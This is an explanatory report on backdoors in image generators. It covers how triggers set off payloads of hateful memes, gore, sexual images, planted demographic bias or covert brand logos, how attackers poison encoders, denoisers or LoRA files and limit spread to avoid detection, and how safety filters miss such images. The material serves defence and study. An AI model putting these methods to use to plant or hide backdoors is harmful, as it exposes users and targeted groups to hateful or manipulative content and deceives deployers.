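# Malicious payloads of image-generator backdoors: unsafe content, bias and covert advertising

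## How an image generator works and what a backdoor can make it do

A text-to-image model, such as the well-known Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and ChatGPT Images, produces an image from a written description called a prompt. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a model. The backdoored model works normally unless the prompt contains a certain word, character or combination of words (the trigger), in which case it produces content the attacker chose (the payload). Researchers have built backdoored models that produce bloody scenes, doctors who are nearly always white, or cars that carry one maker's logo.

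An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering the training data so that a model trained on it learns what the attacker wants. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also change its numerical weights directly and distribute the altered copy.

### From prompt to image

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, and above all Stable Diffusion, which became public in 2022. A diffusion model has three main parts.

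The text encoder splits the prompt into words and pieces of words and converts them into lists of numbers called embeddings. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained on web images and their captions so that a picture and a fitting caption would get similar embeddings.

The denoiser makes the picture. In training, developers add random noise to images, and the network learns to predict that noise from the spoiled image and its caption. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network a few dozen times, removing some of the predicted noise at each step. Connections known as cross-attention link regions of the emerging picture to words in the prompt, so that "dog" mostly affects the area where a dog is taking shape. The program also strengthens the pull of the text.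 At each step it makes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{no text}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{no text}}), \qquad s \geq 1$$

All of this happens in a compressed representation of the image, which the decoder then turns into pixels. Many deployers add a safety filter, a separate program that checks the prompt, the finished image or both, and blocks content that breaks the rules.

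The same prompt produces a different picture each time because the starting noise is random. The prompt "a doctor in a hospital" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex or race, so these depend on the noise and on patterns the model learned in training.

The parts are also separate files, and people swap them. Users of open models download an encoder from one place and a denoiser from another, or load a small add-on file (a LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation") that gives the model a new style or character. An attacker can therefore tamper with any of these files.

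### What counts as a backdoor

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, give a definition in two conditions. Let $G(x \mid p)$ be the distribution of images $x$ that the backdoored model produces for a prompt $p$, and $G^*$ the same for the clean model, which is the model without the backdoor. Let $p^{\tau}$ be the prompt with the trigger in it and $c_t$ the attacker's target. Then

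$$G(x \mid p^{\tau}) \approx G(x \mid c_t) \quad \text{and} \quad G(x \mid p) \approx G^*(x \mid p).$$

A backdoored image generator produces images that match the clean model's unless the trigger is present, in which case they match the attacker's target. A buyer therefore learns little from a few trial prompts.

A malicious prompt comes from a user who knowingly exploits a model's existing abilities to make forbidden images, whereas a backdoor can affect a user who asked for nothing wrong. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* concerns unsafe images generated from prompts as plain as a request for a photo of a cat.

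Bias inherited from ordinary data is harder to distinguish from a backdoor. A model trained on web pictures may draw mostly white male doctors without anyone intending it, and a backdoored model may draw the same pictures. The two cases differ in how the bias got into the model and what triggers it, so an auditor (anyone who tests a model or its training data for hidden behaviour) needs a clean model for comparison.

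Some poisoning only breaks a model. Wang and colleagues describe "implosion", a collapse in image quality when too many conflicting associations accumulate in one model, which some attackers aim to cause. Anyone can see this damage, so it would defeat the purpose of a backdoor, which is useful only while the model still appears to work normally.

"Trigger" can also refer to the harmless activation words that makers of add-ons publish so that users can call up a particular style or character. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of models openly advertised for uses that sharing sites prohibit or restrict, found published activation words for 77% of these models. Many of the words had little connection in meaning to what they activate, so an odd activation word is not a sign of a backdoor. From here on, "trigger" means only one that the attacker keeps secret from the user.

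### Who is harmed

The attacker plants the backdoor. The deployer offers the model to users, often without having trained it. The user writes the prompts, and the audience later sees the images, for example in a brochure or on a news site.

In some schemes the attacker is also the user. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that works as advertised unless the user enters a secret word, which makes it produce sexual or bloody images. The main victim is then the deployer, because its service makes content it forbids.

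A user can unknowingly set off a backdoor in several ways. The trigger may be an everyday word or, as in some attacks that plant social bias, a composite of two or more ordinary words that must appear together. It may also arrive in a prompt that the user copied from a website or had rewritten by a malicious writing tool. If the payload is a violent image, the user is harmed first and will probably blame the deployer. If the image is biased or branded, the user may be happy with it and publish it. The audience then sees an undisclosed advertisement, or pictures of a profession that leave out a group of people.

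### Three relations between payload and prompt

A payload can replace what the user asked for with something else. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting altered a model so that a prompt about boats on a lake produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley (*Rickrolling the Artist*, 2022). The user can see immediately that something is wrong but may not know what it is.

A payload can add something to the image that the user didn't request. For example, a user who asks for a dog may get one in a bloody scene. Whether people notice depends on what is added. Most people would notice blood, but they may mistake a small mark in a corner for a software flaw.

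A payload can also settle a detail that the prompt left open. A user who asks for a doctor gets a white man in a white coat, or a user who asks for an electric car gets a car with a Tesla badge. Some doctors are white men and real cars have badges, so each image matches the prompt and gives the user nothing to complain about. Safety filters do not help either, because neither the prompt nor the image breaks a rule.

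The bias shows only in how often the model draws something. Suppose a clean model draws a white doctor in 60 images out of 100 and the backdoored one in 95. The backdoored model is then only about 1.6 times as likely to produce a white doctor, so a single such image is almost no evidence of a backdoor. Most of those 95 images would have shown a white doctor anyway, and no one can tell which ones the attacker changed.

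The boundaries between the three depend on what people expect. If the prompt didn't mention colour, a black-and-white photograph fills in a detail the prompt left open, but a user who took colour for granted will call it a mistake.

### The first demonstrations

Struppek and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on a text-to-image model through its text encoder, leaving the rest of Stable Diffusion 1.4 unchanged. The altered encoder gave a prompt containing the trigger the embedding of a different description, and the denoiser then drew that description. The trigger could be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "o" that looks just like the Latin letter.

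Struppek and colleagues built two kinds of payload. A "target prompt" backdoor replaced the user's description with a fixed one. A "target attribute" backdoor kept the scene but changed one aspect, for instance by turning the picture black and white. In one example, they tied the word "male" to extra attributes, so that prompts containing the word produced men with those attributes and other prompts were unaffected. They noted that this could introduce inconspicuous biases, and it is an early example of a payload that decides a detail the user left unspecified. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors at once and still work. However, traces of the original prompt sometimes survived a replacement, and the added attributes did not always appear on people with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities.

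The same technique can make a model safer. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and an empty text as the target, so that the encoder treated those words as if they were absent. This suppressed explicit images for prompts that used the words, but not for prompts that imply nudity without naming it, such as one about taking a shower.

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) backdoored the denoiser instead. Their triggers produced three types of change: a small fixed picture in the upper left corner of the image, one object in place of another, or a particular artistic style. The object swap also affected words with related meanings. A model altered to draw cats when the prompt said "dog" drew a kitten for "puppy", even though the tampering hadn't used that word.

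Struppek and colleagues doubted that a simple success rate could describe such behaviour, which they thought had "a more qualitative character", and they mostly compared embeddings. Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether each image showed the payload, which let them count the images that did.

| Payload | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts (clean model: 12.97) |
|---|---|---|
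| Corner patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Corner patch: face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Corner patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black-and-white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that contain the payload. If 1,000 prompts about motorbikes include the trigger and 730 of the images show bicycles, the rate is 73%. The corner patches had the highest success rate and needed much less training than the object and style payloads. Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixel patterns faster than meanings.

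FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the formula compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

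A lower FID is better. In the table, the worst backdoored model scores 13.44 against 12.97 for the clean one, and the dog-to-cat model scores slightly better than the clean one, so nobody could identify the tampered models by their FID. FID values can be compared only within one experiment. Struppek and colleagues, for example, measured 17.05 for the same clean model, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. It is 100 times the cosine similarity of their embeddings, with negative values set to zero, so a similarity of 0.27 gives a score of 27. When a trigger makes a prompt for a dog produce a cat, the image scores lower against "a dog" and higher against "a cat", and Zhai and colleagues tracked both scores. The score may not drop when a payload controls a detail the prompt leaves unspecified, such as a doctor's race, because images of a white doctor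 and a black doctor can both match "a doctor" well.

### One mechanism, several payloads

These early payloads were mostly harmless stand-ins. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested payloads that an actual attacker might want. It splits the backdoor between the text encoder and the denoiser. When the trigger appears, the altered encoder adds a hidden mark to the embedding, and only the altered denoiser responds to the mark. If either altered component is used with a clean version of the other, the images look normal. In a test where the payload was one fixed picture, images generated with both altered components had a structural similarity of about 0.95 to that picture, where 1 means identical. With a clean encoder and the altered denoiser, the similarity was 0.11.

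Jiang and colleagues then changed the payload but used the same mechanism. They generated 100 images for each of three cases and asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about each image. GPT-4o is a vision-language model, which means it can answer questions about pictures.

| Word in the prompt | Payload | Relation to the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | White male doctor | Settles an open detail | 97% |
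| "dog" | Violent or bloody scene | Adds to the request | 98% |
| "electric car" | Tesla logo on the car | Settles an open detail | 94% |

With 100 images per case, gaps of three or four points are within the range of chance, so they are not evidence that any of these payloads is harder to plant than the others. A clean model seldom puts blood into a picture of a dog, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 98%. But white doctors are common even without a backdoor, and Jiang and colleagues showed sample images from the clean model without a count, so the size of the added bias is unknown. The question put to GPT-4o also covered only whether the doctor was white, not whether the doctor was a man. A better measure for such payloads is the bias rate, the share of images that show a chosen attribute, measured for both the clean and the backdoored model. Brand payloads can be measured by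 the logo inclusion rate, the share of images in which a detector finds the target logo. This rate also suits attacks that insert a logo without a trigger.

On ordinary prompts, the backdoored models in the main experiments had CLIP scores between 26.17 and 26.50, compared with 26.85 for the clean model, a difference no user would notice.

An attacker can thus choose the payload and the mechanism separately, and different mechanisms can deliver the same payload. Zhai and colleagues turned dogs into cats in generated images by changing the denoiser, and later researchers did it by changing text encoders alone. Knowing how an attacker got in is therefore little help in predicting what the images will contain. A defence that blocks one route also does not stop an attacker from delivering the same payload through another.

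### The models tested and the models in use

All three studies mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.4, though Jiang and colleagues also tested version 1.5 and an anime variant. These models are old by late 2026. The November edition of Dupple's *The 9 Best AI Image Generators in 2026 (Compared and Ranked)* put OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September, in first place. It also praised Midjourney for style and Google's Nano Banana as a free option. Newer generators follow long prompts better and draw legible text, and many have a different internal design.

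Backdoors still work in the newer designs that researchers have tested. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three text encoders instead of one, but Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, planted backdoors in it with success rates of 99% for replacing the whole scene or swapping an object, 100% for imposing a style and 77% for changing what two figures are doing to each other. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, hid a backdoor in an add-on file and reached success rates of 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) extended the attack to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

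The owners of the leading commercial systems keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot plant a backdoor by these methods or inspect the model for one. An attacker would need access to the training data or to the company itself. No published success rate applies directly to these systems.

Old open models also stay in circulation. In the *Monet* survey by Wang and colleagues, which ran to May 2026, 4,812 of the roughly 22,000 models with a declared base were built on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. That sample covers only models advertised for prohibited or restricted uses, so it shows that people still use the old versions, but not how many do.

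### Cases outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, no one appears to have documented an attacker planting an image payload in a generator that the public uses. The nearest incidents are of other kinds. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers found manipulated models on the model-sharing site of that name. Those models let an outsider send commands to the victim's computer, and the attack did not involve the content of images. In the *Monet* survey, Wang and colleagues counted 23,947 models made for harmful or prohibited purposes on eight sites, but the makers stated those purposes openly, and the survey did not look for hidden payloads.

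Chen, Li and colleagues came closest to a field trial in their work on add-ons. They uploaded poisoned files to Civitai and Liblib, two large sharing sites, with payloads that put a brand logo or a phishing link into the picture. They kept the files private and deleted them after the test. Both sites accepted every file, and the payloads worked in the sites' own image generators. The researchers did not test sexual or violent payloads on these sites because the sites' rules forbid them. They do not claim that the files would have survived later rescans or user complaints.

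That trial also limits what we can conclude from the lack of known cases. According to Chen and colleagues, the sites mainly check visible material, such as preview images and descriptions, and do not inspect the weights for hidden functions. Complaints from angry users would probably expose a crude payload, but users would have no reason to report a logo on a car or a series of similar-looking doctors.

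## Unsafe images from harmless prompts

Most research on unsafe images concerns users who want them. A backdoor can make an image generator produce such images for people who asked for something harmless. In Jiang and colleagues' attack, for example, prompts for pictures of dogs produced violent scenes.

People who want unsafe images seldom need a backdoor. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) asked current image generators for scenes that demean Asian, Black, Jewish or Muslim people, with animals or toy figures in place of humans. The generators returned an image for 92.1% of 14,250 queries, and human annotators judged 95.9% of those images hateful. Even OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which returned the fewest images, produced a hateful one for two thirds of the written descriptions. A backdoor suits an attacker who wants someone else to see hateful images, or who wants to embarrass the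 company that runs the service.

### Content that offends everyone and content that targets a group

Almost anyone would call pornography or gore unsafe as a reply to a prompt about a cat, but a hateful meme may disturb only people who know what it means, since others may see just an ugly cartoon. Happy Merchant, for instance, is a caricature that users of forums such as 4chan post to attack Jews. Pepe the Frog is a cartoon frog with both harmless and racist versions. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Meme to Threat* that such memes often hide their message behind humour and a grinning face.

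An attacker can target a group by choosing as the trigger an everyday word that its members type more often than other people do. Those members will then see most of the payloads. Safety filters may miss images that only this group considers unsafe, because developers usually build filters around content that the general public agrees is unsafe.

### A hateful meme in place of a cat

The main study of this kind of payload is *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, which Wu, Yu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. In their scenario, the attacker either uploads a tampered model to a sharing site or works for an outside firm that trains models for the deployer. The attacker fine-tunes a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of new images. These images are variants of a hateful meme, captioned as photos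 of a cat. The model learns to produce the meme when a user asks for a cat.

Wu and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 2. Their payloads were the cartoon memes Happy Merchant, Pepe the Frog, Porky and Sheeeit. The trigger was "cat" in one series of tests and "dog" in another, and the poisoning sets contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 images. To limit misuse, they did not pair a meme with a word associated with the group it attacks.

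They measured success by similarity to the meme. They generated 100 images from the triggered prompt and used BLIP, a model that (like CLIP) turns images into embeddings, to compare each image with the original meme. The score is the average cosine similarity:

$$S = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} \cos\big(E(x_k),\,E(t)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is a generated image, $t$ is the meme and $E$ is the BLIP encoder. A score of 77% is the average similarity of the images to the meme, not the share of the 100 images that show the meme, so the score is not an attack success rate.

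With five poisoned images, the score reached 77.31% for Happy Merchant but only 52.85% for Pepe the Frog, for which the model drew a mixture of real cats and cartoon-style cats. With 20, the output closely resembled the meme in all four cases. With 50, the cat's ears and whiskers had almost vanished from the Pepe pictures, and the frog's red lips stood out. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model learns some visual features more easily than others, but they didn't investigate why the memes differed.

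Rephrasing the prompt did little to weaken the attack. For Happy Merchant, the scores were 80.93% for a "photo" of a cat, 80.50% for an "image" and 82.05% for a "picture", although the poisoned captions used only one of these phrasings. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, with scores of 82.37% and 79.70%.

The researchers also tried a sexual payload to see whether the method extended beyond memes. The poisoned model drew naked women when the prompt asked for a cat and still drew ordinary dogs when it asked for a dog. They published sample images but no success rate, so the payload is possible, but there is little evidence of how reliably it works. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had used an automatic detector to filter explicit pictures out of its training data, so fine-tuning can evidently restore content that a developer excluded.

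For ethical reasons, Wu and colleagues used no human raters in any of these tests, which they list as a limitation. BLIP can measure how closely a picture resembles Happy Merchant, but not whether a Jewish user would recognise a half-formed version or how much it would upset them.

### Spread to prompts the attacker did not choose

The basic attack was easy to discover because untargeted prompts also produced the memes. When Wu and colleagues tied Happy Merchant to "cat", prompts for a dog, a truck or an airplane also produced pictures that resembled the meme. With 20 poisoned images, the model's FID rose from 40.404 to 91.853. They computed the FID from 2,000 captions of everyday photographs, so a rise this large means the damage reached far beyond cats. An attacker who uses more poisoned images to strengthen the payload also makes the tampering more visible. In one series, the FID was 46.80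 with five poisoned images and 160.26 with 50.

Zhai and colleagues had seen a mild form of this spread when their dog-to-cat backdoor also affected "puppy". A puppy is a dog, however, and a truck has little in common with a cat. Wu and colleagues argue that the model sees more overlap between the two than people do. To test the idea, they had the clean model draw 100 images for each of two prompts, $p$ and $q$, and averaged the similarity over every possible pair:

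$$C(p,q) = \frac{1}{100 \times 100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \cos\big(E(x_i^{p}),\,E(x_j^{q})\big)$$

They call the result conceptual similarity. Of the subjects they tried, trucks were the least similar to cats but still scored 60.49%. In all the cases they tested, the closer a subject was to the trigger by this measure, the more its images resembled the meme.

The pattern is consistent but rests on a handful of subjects. All the test prompts also began with "a photo of a", which appeared in the poisoned captions too and may have caused part of the effect. The shared wording can't explain the whole effect, since the FID also rose sharply on everyday captions, most of which don't use that phrase.

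The spread is a serious weakness for the attacker. A deployer who tried a few ordinary prompts before launch would find antisemitic caricatures among the images of trucks and reject the model, so the attack would never reach the people it was meant for.

Wu and colleagues then showed that an attacker can reduce the spread. In their revised attack, prompts for dogs, trucks and airplanes gave normal pictures again, and the FID for Happy Merchant fell to 49.375. The FID for each of the other three memes was within about two points of the clean model's. The revision also weakened the payload slightly, lowering the similarity score for the cat prompt by 5.39%. The researchers acknowledge that some spread probably remains, because nobody can list every prompt that users might write.

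| "Cat" as the trigger, 20 poisoned images | FID after the spread was reduced (clean model: 40.404) |
|---|---|
| Happy Merchant | 49.375 |
| Pepe the Frog | 42.136 |
| Porky | 40.432 |
| Sheeeit | 42.611 |

A deployer could not spot a two-point increase in FID by looking at images, and would need a clean model to measure it against. Happy Merchant was the strongest payload in these tests and also raised FID the most.

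The revised attack also provides a rough baseline for the similarity scores. In a related test, dog pictures that still resembled Happy Merchant scored 80.16%, and their score fell by only 10.92% when the revised attack made the dogs look normal again. An ordinary dog picture therefore probably scores around 70% against this meme, only about ten points below a successful payload. The baseline differs from meme to meme, so the scores of 52.85% for Pepe and 77.31% for Happy Merchant can't be compared directly.

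### What a safety filter can see

A filter that checks the prompt does not prevent this, because a harmless request such as "a photo of a cat" passes the filter even if the model then generates an unsafe image.

When a backdoor produces an unsafe image from a harmless prompt, filters that check both can no longer use the prompt as evidence of harm. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, on harmful images such as dangerous instructions and forged documents. The model caught 14.6% of them when it received only the image and 43.0% when it also received the prompt. The prompts in that test asked for the harmful content, whereas with a backdoor the prompt would suggest that the image is harmless.

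An image filter checks the finished picture, so it can catch a payload whatever the prompt, if it covers that kind of content. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the checker built into Stable Diffusion works from a list of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "porn". A cartoon frog resembles none of these, and Wu and colleagues report that the checker rates Pepe the Frog as safe. They also cite results for a classifier that covers five kinds of unsafe image, including hateful ones. It was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general, but only 44.19% on hateful memes.

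*UnsafeBench* gives a fuller picture of filters as they stood in 2024. Qu and colleagues tested eight of them on about 10,000 real and generated images. They scored each filter by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, and recall ($R$) is the share of unsafe images that the filter flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a scale where a perfect filter scores 1, the filters averaged close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The best score for hate was 0.533, from an older classifier called Q16, which missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, missed 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Fifty-eight hateful images got past both, and Happy Merchant was among the symbols they missed.

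A standard filter offers some protection against a sexual payload. Stable Diffusion's own checker scored 0.785 on sexual images, although it did worse on generated images (0.727) than on real ones (0.833). It would offer almost no protection against a hateful meme.

### Have the filters improved?

The best general-purpose models are now much better at detecting hateful images, but many dedicated safety tools still miss most of the ones researchers test them on. The most direct evidence comes from Chu and colleagues in November 2026, who first tried seven detectors on 30 hateful pictures of human figures. They then tested five of the detectors on 4,370 generated images in which cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu dolls (a popular toy) replaced people.

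| Detector | Caught, human figures (30 images) | Caught, animal or toy figures (4,370 images) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 67.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 42.5% |
| Q16 | 80% | 57.0% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 28.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0% | not tested |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | not tested |

GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude are general vision-language models, which the researchers gave a written definition of hateful content. LlavaGuard is a vision-language model built for safety checks, and the last two are commercial moderation services. The two columns come from different sets of scenes, so the drop between them is not due only to the animals. The annotators had also seen or read the human versions of the scenes before they labelled the animal versions, so a person without that preparation might well miss some of the pictures that the detectors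 missed.

In the matched pairs of images that Chu and colleagues examined, the detectors reacted much more strongly to exaggerated facial features on a human than to the same features on an animal, which may explain their errors. Q16 gave one anti-Asian caricature a hatefulness score of 0.734, but only 0.342 when a cat replaced the person. This difference is relevant to Pepe the Frog, who is also an animal figure.

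Two methods worked well on this kind of picture. In one, a model describes the image, another rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and a third judges the text. It caught 92.7% of the hateful test images and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.962. The other method, a small vision-language model trained on such images, caught 97.2% and had an F1 score of 0.979. GPT-5.5 alone scored 0.864 on the same test. Both methods may help less with a plain picture of Pepe, because its meaning comes from the people who have used it. A description of a smirking green man would give the judging model little evidence of hate.

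The zeros in the table probably reflect which harms the services cover rather than how well they detect them. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) chose OpenAI's Moderation API as their main tool for identifying unsafe generated images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* because it had the highest agreement with human labels. But OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* listed only six categories of harm for images, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI still tells developers to check which categories apply to text, images or both. A deployer could see good results from this service on nudity and violence and still have no working check for hateful images.

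*FVH-Bench* shows a similar split for its instructions and forgeries. Five dedicated safety models caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of 500 harmful images. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy and 90.8% when Zhu and colleagues had it check for specific harmful functions one by one. With those specific checks, it wrongly flagged none of the 200 harmless images.

A model can also understand a hateful meme without rejecting it. Ma and colleagues showed 39 hateful memes to seven open vision-language models and asked about their content, background and emotional tone. Human experts rated the soundness of the answers between 3.68 and 4.07 out of 5. The models did better when given the meme's name. They lacked reliable safeguards for rejecting hateful material, so a deployer has to tell a vision-language model what to look for.

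Smaller and older models are still weak at detecting hateful memes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score for hateful memes among the models tested, 0.62, and one open model missed nearly 70% of them. Another model accurately described a meme about a family trip in Mexico but missed the cruel joke.

Even for violence and sexual content, people and filters differ on which images are unsafe. For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South collected generated images that they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2, a filter that scores violence, sexual content and dangerous content, rated 55.5% of these images as safe. It did best on violence and worst on the images that participants had called sexually explicit, although sexual content was among the easiest categories in *UnsafeBench*. Filters also have different thresholds. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), four classifiers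 were run on the same set of generated images, and the share classified as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. A single error rate for "safety filters" in general therefore means little.

The gap between obvious and coded content has therefore narrowed for deployers who give a strong vision-language model a precise description of what to find, but it remains wide for those who rely on a ready-made filter. These studies used different images, so the difference between the old 44.19% and the new 73.9% doesn't measure the rate of progress. None of them tested images from a backdoored model. Those images would differ from ordinary memes in a way that matters to a filter, because a weakly planted payload can appear as a blend of two subjects, such as a cat and a caricature.

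### Removing the payload

Many deployers fine-tune a downloaded model to adapt it to a new style, but they should not expect this to remove a backdoor. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of a cartoon car from a film, which had nothing to do with the trigger. The model learned to draw the car, but when prompted for a cat, it still produced images with over 75% similarity to Happy Merchant. Ten pictures is a small training set, and longer training might have more effect on the backdoor.

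Training works better when the deployer knows the trigger. Wu and colleagues recommend collecting user complaints and fine-tuning the model on the reported prompt paired with suitable pictures, so that "cat" produces images of cats again. They also suggest comparing each generated image with known hateful memes, or training a classifier to recognise them. These proposals are reasonable, but Wu and colleagues report no measurements of how well they work. The meme checks would also need constant updating because new memes keep appearing.

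Another approach is concept erasure, which alters a trained model's weights so that it can no longer draw a chosen subject, such as nudity. If erasure worked perfectly, a trigger could not make the model produce nudity, but Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) found in *Erased but Not Forgotten* that a backdoor planted beforehand can survive erasure and bring the content back. The deployer must also name the content in advance, which is easy for nudity but much harder for a meme the deployer has never heard of.

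### Who notices, and when

A user who asks for a cat and gets pornography or a bloody scene can hardly overlook it. A hateful meme is easier to misread. A user who doesn't recognise the Happy Merchant meme may see an ugly cartoon and assume that the software has a fault, while one who does may conclude that the company is antisemitic, or at least careless. Neither has much reason to suspect an outside attacker.

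The backdoor is much harder for the deployer to find before launch, because any word can be the trigger and testing all the plausible ones would take a great many images. A short trial will find the backdoor if the payload has spread to neighbouring prompts, as it did in the basic attack by Wu and colleagues. If the attacker has limited the spread, a trial that misses the trigger will produce only normal images. Wu and colleagues used "cat" and "dog" as triggers in their tests, and any tester might try those words. A rarer word would be harder to find but would also reach fewer victims.

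Once the service is running, even a mediocre image filter can give a warning. Suppose a filter catches 28% of the payload images, as LlavaGuard did with the animal figures, and a user generates four pictures of a cat. If the filter's errors were independent, the chance that it would block at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.28)^4 \approx 73\%.$$

In practice the filter's errors are correlated. The payload images all resemble the same meme, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss the others. Filters also block harmless pictures by mistake, so one blocked picture of a cat is no reason to suspect a backdoor. But if a filter keeps blocking pictures of cats and hardly ever blocks pictures of horses, the deployer has good reason to inspect the model. To see this pattern, the deployer must record which prompts led to blocked images, not just how many images were blocked.

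User reports are even more informative. A complaint about a shocking cat picture usually includes the prompt, which contains the trigger, so the deployer can enter the prompt again, see the payload and withdraw the model. This depends on whether someone complains and whether the person who reads the complaint understands it. If the payload is a meme that only one community recognises, the first reports will probably come from that community, and a support worker who doesn't know the meme may file them under poor image quality.

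## Demographic and political bias

Planted bias is a deliberate, hidden change in how often an attribute, such as a person's apparent age, sex or skin colour, appears when the prompt leaves it open. For an attribute $a$, such as "female", and a prompt $p$ that doesn't mention it, the size of the planted bias is

$$\Delta(a,p) = P_{\text{backdoored}}(a \mid p) - P_{\text{clean}}(a \mid p).$$

If the clean model draws a woman in 9% of its pictures of professors and the backdoored model does so in 69%, the planted bias is 60 percentage points.

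Inherited bias is the skew that the clean model already has, largely because of its training images. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) separates inherited bias from bias planted by a backdoor, but measures both by subtracting a "desired" rate from the observed rate. An auditor can use that difference to check whether a model's images are fair, but has to subtract the clean model's rate instead to find out whether someone tampered with the model.

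### The bias that ordinary generators already have

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures. Even for occupations historically associated with women, such as teaching and social work, they appeared in 57.6%. Women hold 48% of scientific jobs in the United States but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the version. A face-analysis program judged the sex of each person, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 48 of 50 sampled images. The same program classified 59.1% of the people as white and 9.7% as Black.

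Commercial generators have strong defaults too. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image for photorealistic pictures of "a person" and three near-synonyms, collecting 1,600 images from each model. About 96% of the people looked white. The two models differed sharply in the sex of the people they depicted, and the output of OpenAI's model also varied strongly with the word used.

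| Wording | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Replacing "a human being" with "someone" in the prompt lowered the share of men in GPT Image 1.5's images by about 72 percentage points. Balestri attributes this to the model associating "someone" with women. An auditor who found such a shift in a downloaded model might well mistake the word for a backdoor trigger. A large shift on a harmless word is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the clean model doesn't show the same shift.

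A different generator can't replace the clean model as a baseline for bias, because generators differ in their biases. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which compared six recent models on hospital professions, every model drew only female nurses, and five drew men in 92% to 100% of their pictures of surgeons. The sixth, FLUX, drew more female than male surgeons, and women made up 83% of its hospital directors. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), OpenAI's DALL-E 3 favoured women as chief executives, pilots and scientists, while the other three models mostly drew men.

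An earlier version of the same generator is also a poor baseline. In Gupta and Brown's data, women made up 17% of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 55% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This 38-point difference arose without any attack and is as large as some of the planted biases described below. An auditor therefore needs a trusted copy of the same version as the model being audited, and has to give both the same prompts.

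Inherited bias also limits what an attacker can add. If a clean model draws 95 out of 100 scientists as men, an attacker who wants more men can change at most five pictures. Jiang and colleagues' white male doctor was this kind of payload, because it followed a stereotype that many models already have. A payload that runs against the stereotype can change far more pictures, but it is also easier to notice when someone compares the backdoored model with the clean one.

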